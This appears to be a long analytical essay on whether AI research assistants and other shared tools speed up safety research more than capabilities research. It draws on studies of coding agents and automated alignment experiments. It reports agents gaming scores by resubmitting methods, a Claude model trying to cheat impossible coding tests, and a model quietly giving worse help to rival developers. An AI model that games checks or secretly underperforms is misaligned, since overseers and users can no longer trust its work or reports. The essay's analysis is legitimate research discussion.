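Building a tool for a particular group does little to keep others from benefiting if anyone can copy it. EleutherAI could not have stopped Mamba's designers from using Pythia, and probably would not have wanted to. Targeting works better when the tool does something that few other people need. Somebody building a customer service chatbot has little reason to copy an internal value from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, so TransformerLens will probably be used mostly by interpretability researchers, even though its licence lets anyone use it. People outside the field can still use its findings. In 2022, the designers of another new architecture tested it on a pattern-copying task that came from interpretability research.

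Reserving computing for safety researchers is much more effective, because an A100 that is running a safety experiment can't run anything else. It is also cheap, because the field is so small. At full use, the Center for AI Safety's 256 GPUs supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, which would give 600 technical researchers around 3,700 hours each, several times what the Carnegie Mellon training runs needed. If a funder instead opened a pool to all AI researchers, and safety research got 3% of it, in line with its share of articles, the pool would have to be more than 30 times as large to give safety researchers the same amount.

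Someone has to decide which work qualifies as safety research, though. Under ETO's definition, a project on detecting pedestrians in fog could get time on a safety cluster. A stricter panel would still face hard cases, because 457 of the conference safety papers are about alignment training, the area that produced RLHF. A funder who wants to avoid another RLHF could favour topics with less commercial use, such as control, which had only nine papers in eight years.

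Grants and mentoring are like computing in that money and a supervisor's time are also limited. Tagade and colleagues thank two philanthropic funders and MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 conference papers on safety, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder. Grants and mentoring also help a researcher who has plenty of GPUs but no time to work on safety.

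Owners can enforce access rules only on tools they run on their own machines, as Google does with Colab and OpenAI with GPT-4.1. But these rules usually restrict what users do, and safety researchers often have to break them, for example by training a model to behave badly in order to study it. OpenAI could let approved researchers test rejected models on a closed system without releasing them to customers. It would then have to decide who counts as a safety researcher, and the many authors with no link to a specialist organisation would find it hardest to prove that they qualify.

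## AI research assistants: who uses them and what they gain

Most AI research assistants, like GPT-4.1, run on the computers of a few companies, which charge for each use and decide which requests to refuse. The assistants also do more of a researcher's own work than any earlier shared tool did.

### What an assistant does in a research project

Most current assistants are agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser and a command line. It runs inside a program that lets it act, read the result and act again. The researcher may check every step or leave the agent to work for days.

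In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents entire projects. In one, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a way to detect when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model expects. It searched the literature, considered six approaches and wrote code to test them. It rented GPUs, and when four of the machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. It caught a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its main finding. Then it wrote a paper, sent drafts to AI reviewing services and revised it after each review.

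People still chose the question, set the budget, supplied the login details and repaired a bug in the software that ran the agent. They also asked for a rewrite of the paper because the first version was unreadable. The final version was still poor, but the engineering worked.

### Prices, limits and staged access

Suppliers usually charge by the token. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it charged $10 per million tokens that the model read and $50 per million that it wrote. Agents use many tokens because they reread the record of their work at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to fix a program, reading 60,000 tokens and writing 2,000 at each step. It reads 3 million tokens, for $30, and writes 100,000, for $5, so the repair costs $35 before any discount for repeated text.

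Unlike an old copy of PyTorch, which a research group can keep for as long as it likes, Fable 5 is available only while Anthropic offers it. Anthropic planned to include the model in its subscriptions for only the first two weeks, because it expected more demand than it could reliably serve. At one point it suspended all access to the model, then later restored it.

The quality of the service also depends on the subject. Separate AI systems screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model at launch. Even "What is protein?" triggered the switch at first, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic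 also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, which a hospital with confidential records might not accept.

Anthropic and OpenAI give selected users access to models with fewer restrictions. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, and Anthropic first offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect important software. Glasswing had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic planned a similar programme for a small number of biologists. OpenAI also vets the people who get unrestricted access to its best hacking models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). These programmes select people for their work in cybersecurity or biology, so an alignment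 researcher at a university has no obvious way to qualify.

### Anthropic's limit on helping rivals

Anthropic also tried to stop Fable 5 from speeding up other frontier developers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card, the model's technical report. The card describes measures that limit help with frontier language model development, including software for training across many machines and AI chip design. The model would still answer these requests, but less well, and the user would not know. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company estimated that the new measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

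Researchers objected immediately. A student whose experiment failed could not have told whether the idea was bad or the assistant had deliberately given worse help. Critics also feared that the rule would keep academics from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* explained that Anthropic apologised the next day and kept the restriction but made it visible. Users whose requests trigger it now learn that they are getting a weaker model or a refusal.

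This rule may be more workable than a general ban on reckless research, because code for training a model on thousands of GPUs looks quite different from a script that fine-tunes a small one. But it probably slows rivals only a little, since they can still use Opus 4.8, other companies' assistants or their own models. It also does not slow Anthropic.

Restricted access to models has already hindered outside research on AI's risks. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how close AI is to automating AI research, which matters a great deal for safety. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because of the limits on Fable 5, so they used Opus 4.8 and continued to seek better access.

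### Who uses assistants

The best evidence of who uses AI assistants comes from programmers, because many publish their code on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million contributions by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, a modest and shrinking lead over other countries. They also estimated that AI use increased quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

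Less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Experienced programmers may be quicker to notice when the AI is wrong. The data end in 2024, before agents became common.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at AI research more directly, covering more than 2,000 open-source code collections from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can check before adding them to a project) contained traces of AI-written code. The true share is certainly higher, because developers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. The figure also leaves out private code and doesn't separate safety research from capabilities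 research.

Frontier developers' own statements suggest that they use AI research assistants heavily. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped post-train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution, so outsiders can't easily check it.

For scientists in general, the clearest gains are in writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large collections of preprints (papers posted online before formal review) and found that language models speed up writing manuscripts, lower barriers for people whose first language isn't English, and lead authors to a wider range of earlier work. Help with English should narrow the gap between native speakers and other researchers, since native speakers need it less. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that sophisticated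 language is becoming an unreliable sign of good science, so some of the growth in the number of papers may come from weak papers that are well written.

### From a 19% slowdown to twice as many pull requests

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI tools. Because the trial was randomised, it is strong evidence about the tools of early 2025, but agents have improved so much since then that it can't settle how they affect developers' speed today.

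*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use AI tools with no token limit. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

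AI may not have caused all of that increase, and the estimate of its effect depends on the comparison used. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the trend among that person's coworkers, much as Rock did with companies and TensorFlow.

| What the estimate compares | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| All active developers, early 2025 and April 2026 | 2.09 times as many |
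| The same developer before and after, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 times |
| As above, but also removing changes that affected everybody in a given month | 1.46 times |
| Average effect of adoption, against colleagues who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14 to 1.18 times, statistically weak |

He and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.46. They think the lowest figures are too low because the methods behind them count much of the company-wide growth in early 2026 as unrelated to AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The company was unusually keen on AI, so the results are closer to an upper limit than an average.

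The extra pull requests seem to contain real work, not the same work split into smaller pieces to meet the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain was about 44% in repositories started since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. Research code is often new, so researchers may gain more than a company with an old product, although nobody in this study was doing AI safety research.

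Heavy use was expensive. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the April rate, a five-person research group would spend about $51,000 a year, enough to rent an H100 for roughly 14,500 hours at October's median advertised price. Unlike a well-funded laboratory, a small one may have to choose between buying tokens and renting GPUs.

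### Why more code doesn't mean as many more products

All this code has to be reviewed. At the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of pull requests that developers later reverted did not rise, but that is a crude measure of quality that misses problems that appear much later.

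Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that the gain from AI tools shrinks at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used AI autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software.

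They explain this with the economics of weak links. If AI writes the code but people still have to review it and prepare the release, the human work limits the final output. A standard formula for combining two inputs is

output = (½ × AI⁻ᵏ + ½ × human⁻ᵏ)^(−1/k)

where both inputs start at 1. The number k is higher when one input is a worse substitute for the other. Demirer and colleagues' estimate corresponds to k = 3. With the equal weights used here for illustration, doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and even an unlimited amount of AI-written code would raise it by hardly any more. The only way to go further is to speed up the human work or hand some of it to AI as well.

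Customer demand may also limit the gains. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in three of them, sharply in two, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The study has little information on quality and doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves.

A research project also has parts that can hold it back, such as a small group's only GPU and the people who have to decide what a result means.

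### Agents that looked for remedies to ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten safety problems for which a computer can score each attempt. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (cleverly worded requests that get a model to ignore its safety training). Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and Wen is at Berkeley.

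For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each picked a method and described it in writing before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers. Each agent then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one H200 GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It posted the result where the other four could read it and started again.

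A method's score on each safety test is how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closes. If it raises a model's result from 60% to 80%, it has closed half the gap. The team combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. Closing 40%, 40% and 20% of the gaps gives a score of about 32%, but closing 50%, 50% and none gives zero. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

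For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, a system that holds open-ended conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience, for ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

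The comparison strongly favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues recognise. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and learned from every result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. A researcher who saw that an idea had failed on one test could have tried to fix it. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the agents did, because some methods will have scored well by luck.

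The agents were cheap, though, at about $4 an hour each in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour that the team paid researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than eight hours of one researcher's time. The 150 training runs would add about 75 GPU-hours, plus the cost of testing. A university group could afford this, and the team has published its code.

The agents weren't especially original. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, building on an approach people published in 2023. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, but all of them had read the same human-written literature. The team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

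Another experiment required access that few outsiders have. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The experiment measured only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce, so the two versions may differ more in other ways.

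### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that no automatic test could settle. They took the central question of a good paper that wasn't yet public, gave it to an agent that couldn't look up the answer, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting unfamiliar data in tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional money for GPUs.

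The human authors rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six. They thought the agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but had tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and given up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When the other agent's first detectors failed, it argued that no such detector could exist, which one author called "a huge leap".

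Each agent spent less than half of its model credits. Both had an AI reviewer that never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The work on personas did produce one result that interested the experts. Training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it broadly misaligned.

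The team repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. This agent found better data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and also failed to contribute anything new.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. The team discloses that some of its leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. The rejections are still believable because the faults were so basic. The explanation is less certain, and the coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or fixed on an idea too early.

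### Do assistants help safety research more or less than capabilities research?

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known failure | Answer an open question |
| Feedback | A score after each short training run | Written reviews by AI systems |
| Final judge | Tests and automated conversations | Authors of the original papers |
| Main result | Improvement on all ten failures | Both papers rejected |

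Both teams used Claude Opus 4.8 in their main experiments, so a stronger model can't explain why one set of agents succeeded. Frequent, reliable feedback probably explains much of the difference. Improving a small model is also easier than writing a paper that a leading conference would accept, and some of Chen and colleagues' winning methods might have been rejected from such a conference for lack of originality.

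Neither experiment measures relative uplift, which would require comparing how much the same assistants increase the output of safety groups and capabilities groups. Chen and colleagues studied only safety problems. Kirgis and colleagues' two questions would probably count as safety research under ETO's broad definition, and neither was about building a more powerful model. Agents have also done well on capabilities problems that a computer can score. In one experiment that Kirgis and colleagues mention, agents beat human experts at improving the training of models about as capable as GPT-2.

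Which group gains more from AI research assistants may therefore depend on how much of each group's work a computer can check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment includes important tasks whose results are hard to judge. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing and still contain mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. For example, it can be hard to tell whether a model has stopped deceiving people or has learned to hide it better. By contrast, a capabilities researcher whose new method makes a model worse at mathematics will usually see its score fall.

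Chen and colleagues partly share this concern. They expect some serious failures to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. But frontier developers have open-ended problems too, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on solving them. If much of it does, today's agents will help frontier developers less than the scored experiments suggest.

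Safety researchers could gain more from AI research assistants by turning vague worries into reliable tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine the best ones. A small safety group with a good new test could run such a search for little more than $1,000, but it would still have to check whether the winning method had solved the problem or only passed the test.

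## What the cases share, and whether they predict who AI assistants will serve

The six kinds of tool covered so far differ most in who pays for them, whether the supply runs out, and what else a researcher needs to use them well.

| Tool | Who pays | Who steers | Rationed? | Scarce complement | Who gained most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | Google, Meta and chip makers | The same companies | No | Data, skilled staff, GPUs | In market value, firms with AI-skilled staff; in research, unknown | Good on share prices, poor on research |
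| Free notebooks | Google | Google | Yes, by time limits and rules | Bigger GPUs | People without a GPU | User counts, no causal study |
| The Hub | Model developers and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying | Not for downloads | GPUs for large models, training data | Probably applied and academic users | Good on downloads, poor on users |
| Rented GPUs | Users | Cloud companies and Nvidia | Yes, by price and contract | Money and steady demand | Buyers who commit for years | Good on prices, poor on universities |
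| Targeted safety tools | Philanthropists, governments, some frontier developers | Their makers | Only the computing | Researchers' time, access to the newest models | Safety researchers | Individual projects |
| AI assistants | Users, by token or subscription | Mostly frontier developers | Yes, by price, limits and refusals | GPUs, judgement, reliable tests | Not yet clear | Good on coding, poor on research |

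Companies paid for most of the general-purpose tools and kept most of the control over them. The cases otherwise differ in who benefits most, since frameworks can help the best-equipped groups most and free notebooks help the worst-equipped. An AI assistant is as general-purpose as a framework, but its supplier can ration it like a GPU, so it isn't clear which older tool to compare it with.

### The argument from precedent

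The case against giving research assistants to everyone often starts from this record. Written out in full, it needs four premises.

1. General-purpose tools have had most of their use outside safety research.
2. They have raised the output of capabilities research by at least as large a factor as the output of safety research.
3. Speeding up both kinds of research by the same factor makes a catastrophe more likely.
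4. AI research assistants resemble the older tools in the ways that matter.

If all four are true, assistants open to everyone will probably increase the risk of a catastrophe. They might still be worth having for other reasons, such as faster medical research.

The claim about use is true but not very informative, because safety researchers are few and most other users don't push the frontier. A historical argument depends on the claim about output, which nobody has measured. Rock found that TensorFlow was worth most to firms with AI-skilled staff, but he measured market value rather than output. The compute divide widened while free tools were spreading, but leading research also came to require more computing. Who gained more varied by case. Frontier developers gained the most commercially from human feedback, while open-weight models helped university groups studying misalignment more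 than they helped frontier developers. Equal factors are a reasonable default for a framework, because everybody gets the same code, but the historical record doesn't establish that they are equal.

### If a tool doubles both kinds of research

Suppose capabilities research gets 98 units of effort a year and safety research gets 2. These numbers are illustrative and leave out applied work that doesn't push the frontier. If a new tool doubles what each unit produces, yearly output rises to 196 and 4, and the ratio stays at 49 to 1. The difference doubles from 96 to 192, but it doesn't determine which side reaches its goal first.

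The tool does change the timing. Suppose building a dangerous system takes 980 units of capabilities research and finding a way to control it takes 16 units of safety research. Without the tool, researchers find the control method in year 8 and build the dangerous system in year 10. With the tool, they do so in years 4 and 5. The method still comes first, but developers have one year to test and adopt it instead of two.

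Laws and institutions don't speed up just because researchers do. Suppose a law takes six years to draft, pass and bring into force. Without the tool, it would come into force four years before the dangerous system arrives, but with the tool it would be a year too late. Assistants might help officials draft the law, but they can't do much to speed up elections, consultations and court cases. If drafting takes two of the six years and assistants halve that, the law comes into force in year 5, just as the system arrives.

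This is a good reason to worry about a tool that helps everybody equally, but only if safety research is ahead. If the control method needed 24 units instead of 16, it would arrive in year 12 without the tool, two years after the dangerous system, and in year 6 with the tool, one year after. Doubling the speed of both kinds of research would then halve the dangerous period, but the period would also start sooner. So the claim that an even speed-up increases risk is plausible mainly because society needs time to respond.

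### Bottlenecks

A tool rarely speeds up every part of a project. If f is the share of the work that it speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share goes, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days without an assistant, and the assistant works ten times as fast as a person (k = 10). If the assistant can do half the work, 50 days shrink to 5, so the project takes 55 days, or 1.8 times as fast. If it can do 80% of the work, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, or 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast assistant would make the project only 2 times as fast in the first case and 5 times as fast in the second.

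The table applies these factors to the earlier example, with 16 units of safety research needed for the control method.

| | Capabilities output per year | Safety output per year | Ratio | Dangerous system | Control method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 98 | 2 | 49 | Year 10 | Year 8 |
| Tool doubles both | 196 | 4 | 49 | Year 5 | Year 4 |
| f = 0.8 for capabilities, 0.5 for safety | 350 | 3.6 | 96 | Year 2.8 | Year 4.4 |
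| f = 0.5 for capabilities, 0.8 for safety | 178 | 7.1 | 25 | Year 5.5 | Year 2.2 |

Everyone has the same assistant in the last two rows. In one, safety research loses its lead, and the dangerous system arrives more than a year and a half before anyone can control it. In the other, safety research gains more than three years. So the share of each field's work that the assistant can do matters more here than the number of people who use it.

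The formula is crude because it assumes that people keep doing the same kinds of project and that f is fixed, although f has been growing. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes how its staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that could write and edit entire files.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that could still hold research back: human labour, computing for experiments, computing to run the assistants, and good data. For example, if assistants can do everything except choose which idea to pursue, the supply of people with good research taste will limit the pace.

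Early successes may also make f look larger than it is. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot takes the low-hanging fruit, so the first baskets fill quickly, but people still have to climb for the rest.

### Why capabilities research might gain more

As *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues, capabilities research offers clearer feedback than alignment research. The main reason is that researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would act against its users by giving it the chance. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system.

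Combining the results of several tests is also hard. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. All three will miss it only one time in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they always make the same mistakes, in which case running three is no better than running one. Assistants could make this worse, because many copies of the same model may all make a mistake that a varied group of people would not all make.

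An assistant can still produce papers despite these difficulties, but somebody has to check them carefully. This checking can be a lot of work, and it is part of the work that doesn't get faster. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites figures from Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. A false claim to have passed a coding test is fairly easy to catch, but a flawed argument that a model is safe might not be. Fields such as physics have relied on later experiments to correct errors of that kind, but a developer that has already released a dangerous model may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

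*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that alignment researchers have to show that nobody can make a system do certain things, while capabilities researchers have to show what it can do. A coding model that solves 999 problems out of 1,000 is excellent, but a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon 999 times out of 1,000 may not be safe enough, because an attacker can keep asking.

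### Why safety research might gain more

Assistants are good at running the large numbers of tests needed to show that a failure is rare. Passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure gives about 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand. Writing and grading that many tests by hand could take a small team months. An agent could do it in days, although the result would cover only the kinds of situation that the tests sample.

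A computer can also score much safety research. Chen and colleagues chose their ten alignment failures partly because a shortage of human researchers' time was holding up progress on them. The training runs were short, so an assistant could speed up nearly the whole cycle of proposing a method, running the experiment and checking the result. Frontier developers may have to wait weeks for a large training run, however quickly an assistant writes the code.

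Small safety groups may also lack more of the skills an assistant can supply. A frontier developer can assign an experienced engineer to each part of a project, whereas two interpretability researchers may have nobody who knows how to split a model across several GPUs. An assistant might let them do a project they otherwise couldn't, rather than just help them finish it sooner.

On balance, f is probably large for finding and fixing known failures, and much smaller for deciding whether a new system is safe overall. This fits with some alignment theorists finding today's models useful for programming but not for philosophy. If f does differ in this way, safety research could produce far more remedies while the final decision about releasing a model takes almost as long as before. Good tests would help, but they have to be varied, because when Chen and colleagues let agents improve a model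 on only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

Nobody has measured f for either field, so these are informed guesses. A useful study would have safety and capabilities researchers log their time for several months, then randomly give some of them access to better assistants. The logs would have to include time spent checking the assistants' work, which people tend to forget when they estimate the time they have saved.

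### When assistants help to build better assistants

In the model so far, the tool's quality is fixed, but capabilities research also produces better assistants. PyTorch helped people build better models too, but those models couldn't write much of the next PyTorch.

Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to reach the same capability. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency makes models 0.6% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability helps researchers find improvements 0.5% faster. Multiplying the two gives the strength of the loop, 0.3. Earlier discoveries also make later ones easier or harder to find. If that effect adds 0.4, the total is 0.7.

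Without added people or computing, progress slows down if the total is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total would exceed 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. Companies' reports of how much faster their engineers work suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, which is below the threshold but seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and self-reported gains are weak evidence.

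Frontier developers can use a new assistant before anyone else, but bottlenecks limit the value of this head start. Suppose assistants double in speed every year and a developer keeps each new one to itself for six months. When the developer's assistant has k = 10, outsiders have one with k = 7.1. If f = 0.8 for both groups, the developer works only 12% faster than it would with the public version. If an assistant could do all the work (f = 1), the same head start would make the developer 41% faster. Early access therefore matters more as assistants become able to do whole projects.

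### Does safety research end up making AI more capable?

Even a tool that only safety researchers used could speed up capabilities research, because some safety work makes models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call these side effects capabilities externalities. Training a model to be more truthful, for instance, can mean making it more honest, making it better at judging how sure it should be, or teaching it more facts. Those extra facts make the model more useful for almost any task, including dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika raise the same concern about training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer smarter models.

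They advise researchers to measure both effects. Suppose a model recognises 60% of unusual inputs and answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly. One method raises recognition of unusual inputs to 70% and leaves accuracy on ordinary questions at 80%. Another raises recognition to 70% and accuracy to 88%. The two methods score the same on the safety test, but only the first clearly improves the balance between safety and capabilities. In image recognition, more accurate models tend to be better at spotting unusual inputs, so a safety method should improve detection by more than the increase in accuracy alone would.

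Some researchers reply that they need more capable systems to study the most serious problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities and then use the results. This is an argument against a safety group building a better general-purpose assistant, but the group could still use one that already exists, and the argument may even support doing so.

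Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) takes a less strict view and suggests weighing the benefit of having a safety application earlier against the harm from any general acceleration. A tool that helps governments negotiate would hardly affect AI progress, but one that automates alignment research might, because some of the methods would also automate capabilities research. This approach seems more reasonable than a rule against all side effects, but it requires an estimate of how much harm a month's acceleration does, and people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about that too.

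### Can alignment researchers keep a tool to themselves?

Supporters of an approach called cyborgism want alignment researchers to think alongside a language model, while the person makes all the decisions about direction. They hope to get help with difficult ideas without building an agent that pursues goals. But they see the risk of capabilities researchers adopting the same tools as one of the plan's biggest weaknesses. They could avoid public demonstrations or make the software awkward to set up, but other people will try harder to get the tools if they work well.

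Another worry is that useful tools tend to become more like agents. Once researchers have recorded thousands of examples of a person steering a model, somebody will be tempted to train a model to do the steering. A project that began by keeping people in control could then become ordinary capabilities research.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, offers a partial answer, which is to concentrate on the parts of a tool that are hard to use for anything else. A funder could pay for a collection of flawed safety arguments with the mistakes marked, which a capabilities team would have little reason to copy. It could also pay for a test of whether an assistant can find such mistakes, persuade a company to reserve computing power for automated safety research, or help a regulator learn to use the tools.

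A small head start could matter if it changes which capability comes first. In the earlier case where the control method needed 24 units and arrived two years late, raising safety output by 20% would bring the method forward to year 10, when the dangerous system arrives. That is only 0.4 extra units a year, or 0.4% of the two fields' combined output. A general-purpose tool would have to help safety research much more than capabilities research to have the same effect.

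One objection is that companies would soon have built these applications anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that a head start may last only weeks or months for a product with a large market. They recommend applications that companies neglect, and datasets that will still be useful when the next model comes out. They also argue that speeding up a good application is easier than slowing down a dangerous one, because one group can do it without anyone else's agreement. But a group that wants to speed up a dangerous application doesn't need anyone else's agreement either.

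Faster tools could also change what alignment researchers choose to study. Suppose an assistant makes work on an easy topic 3.6 times as fast and work on a hard one 1.8 times as fast. If half the people working on the hard topic switch to the easy one, where they can publish more, the hard topic advances at only 0.9 times its old pace. The field would publish more than before but make slower progress on the problem it most needs to solve. Funders could counteract this by paying people to stay on the hard topic, but they would first have to avoid judging researchers by their number of papers.

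### Carlsmith's case for using AI labour on safety

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up capabilities research. In the other, people use AI that is still safe to get better at making the next generation safe, estimating its risks, and holding back development when necessary. He wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. If developers can apply huge amounts of AI labour to capabilities while safety research still depends on people, he expects them to lose control of their systems unless they slow down a lot. He says rejecting AI help now would be "giving up pre-emptively on the most powerful tool in the toolbox".

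This is a strong reply to anyone who wants safety researchers to avoid assistants while frontier developers use them heavily. In the bottleneck table, that would leave safety output at 2 while capabilities output rose to 178 or 350. It is a weaker reply to someone who wants to restrict assistants for everyone, because then capabilities research would slow too. Carlsmith thinks lasting global restraint would be very hard to achieve but still considers restraint extremely important, even if automated safety research works.

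Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet overpower humanity. Time spent there is especially valuable, so he suggests it could be a good stage to slow down. Some critics doubt that the sweet spot exists, or think developers will pass through it too quickly to benefit. He takes both possibilities seriously, but replies that better safeguards, such as stronger cybersecurity, can make the sweet spot larger, and that AI can help build them.

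One reader of the essay pointed out that different developers have different limits. A careful company might pause in its sweet spot for two years while a careless one goes straight through. Carlsmith agrees that his picture simplifies this. The objection is particularly relevant to assistants open to everyone, because the careless company can use them too.

The table pairs his three main objections to using AI for safety with possible replies. The replies draw on his essay and on the experiments with automated researchers.

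| Objection | Possible reply | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| People can't tell whether the AI's safety work is any good | Start with problems that have reliable tests, and let people judge the rest | Whether the most important problems will ever have such tests |
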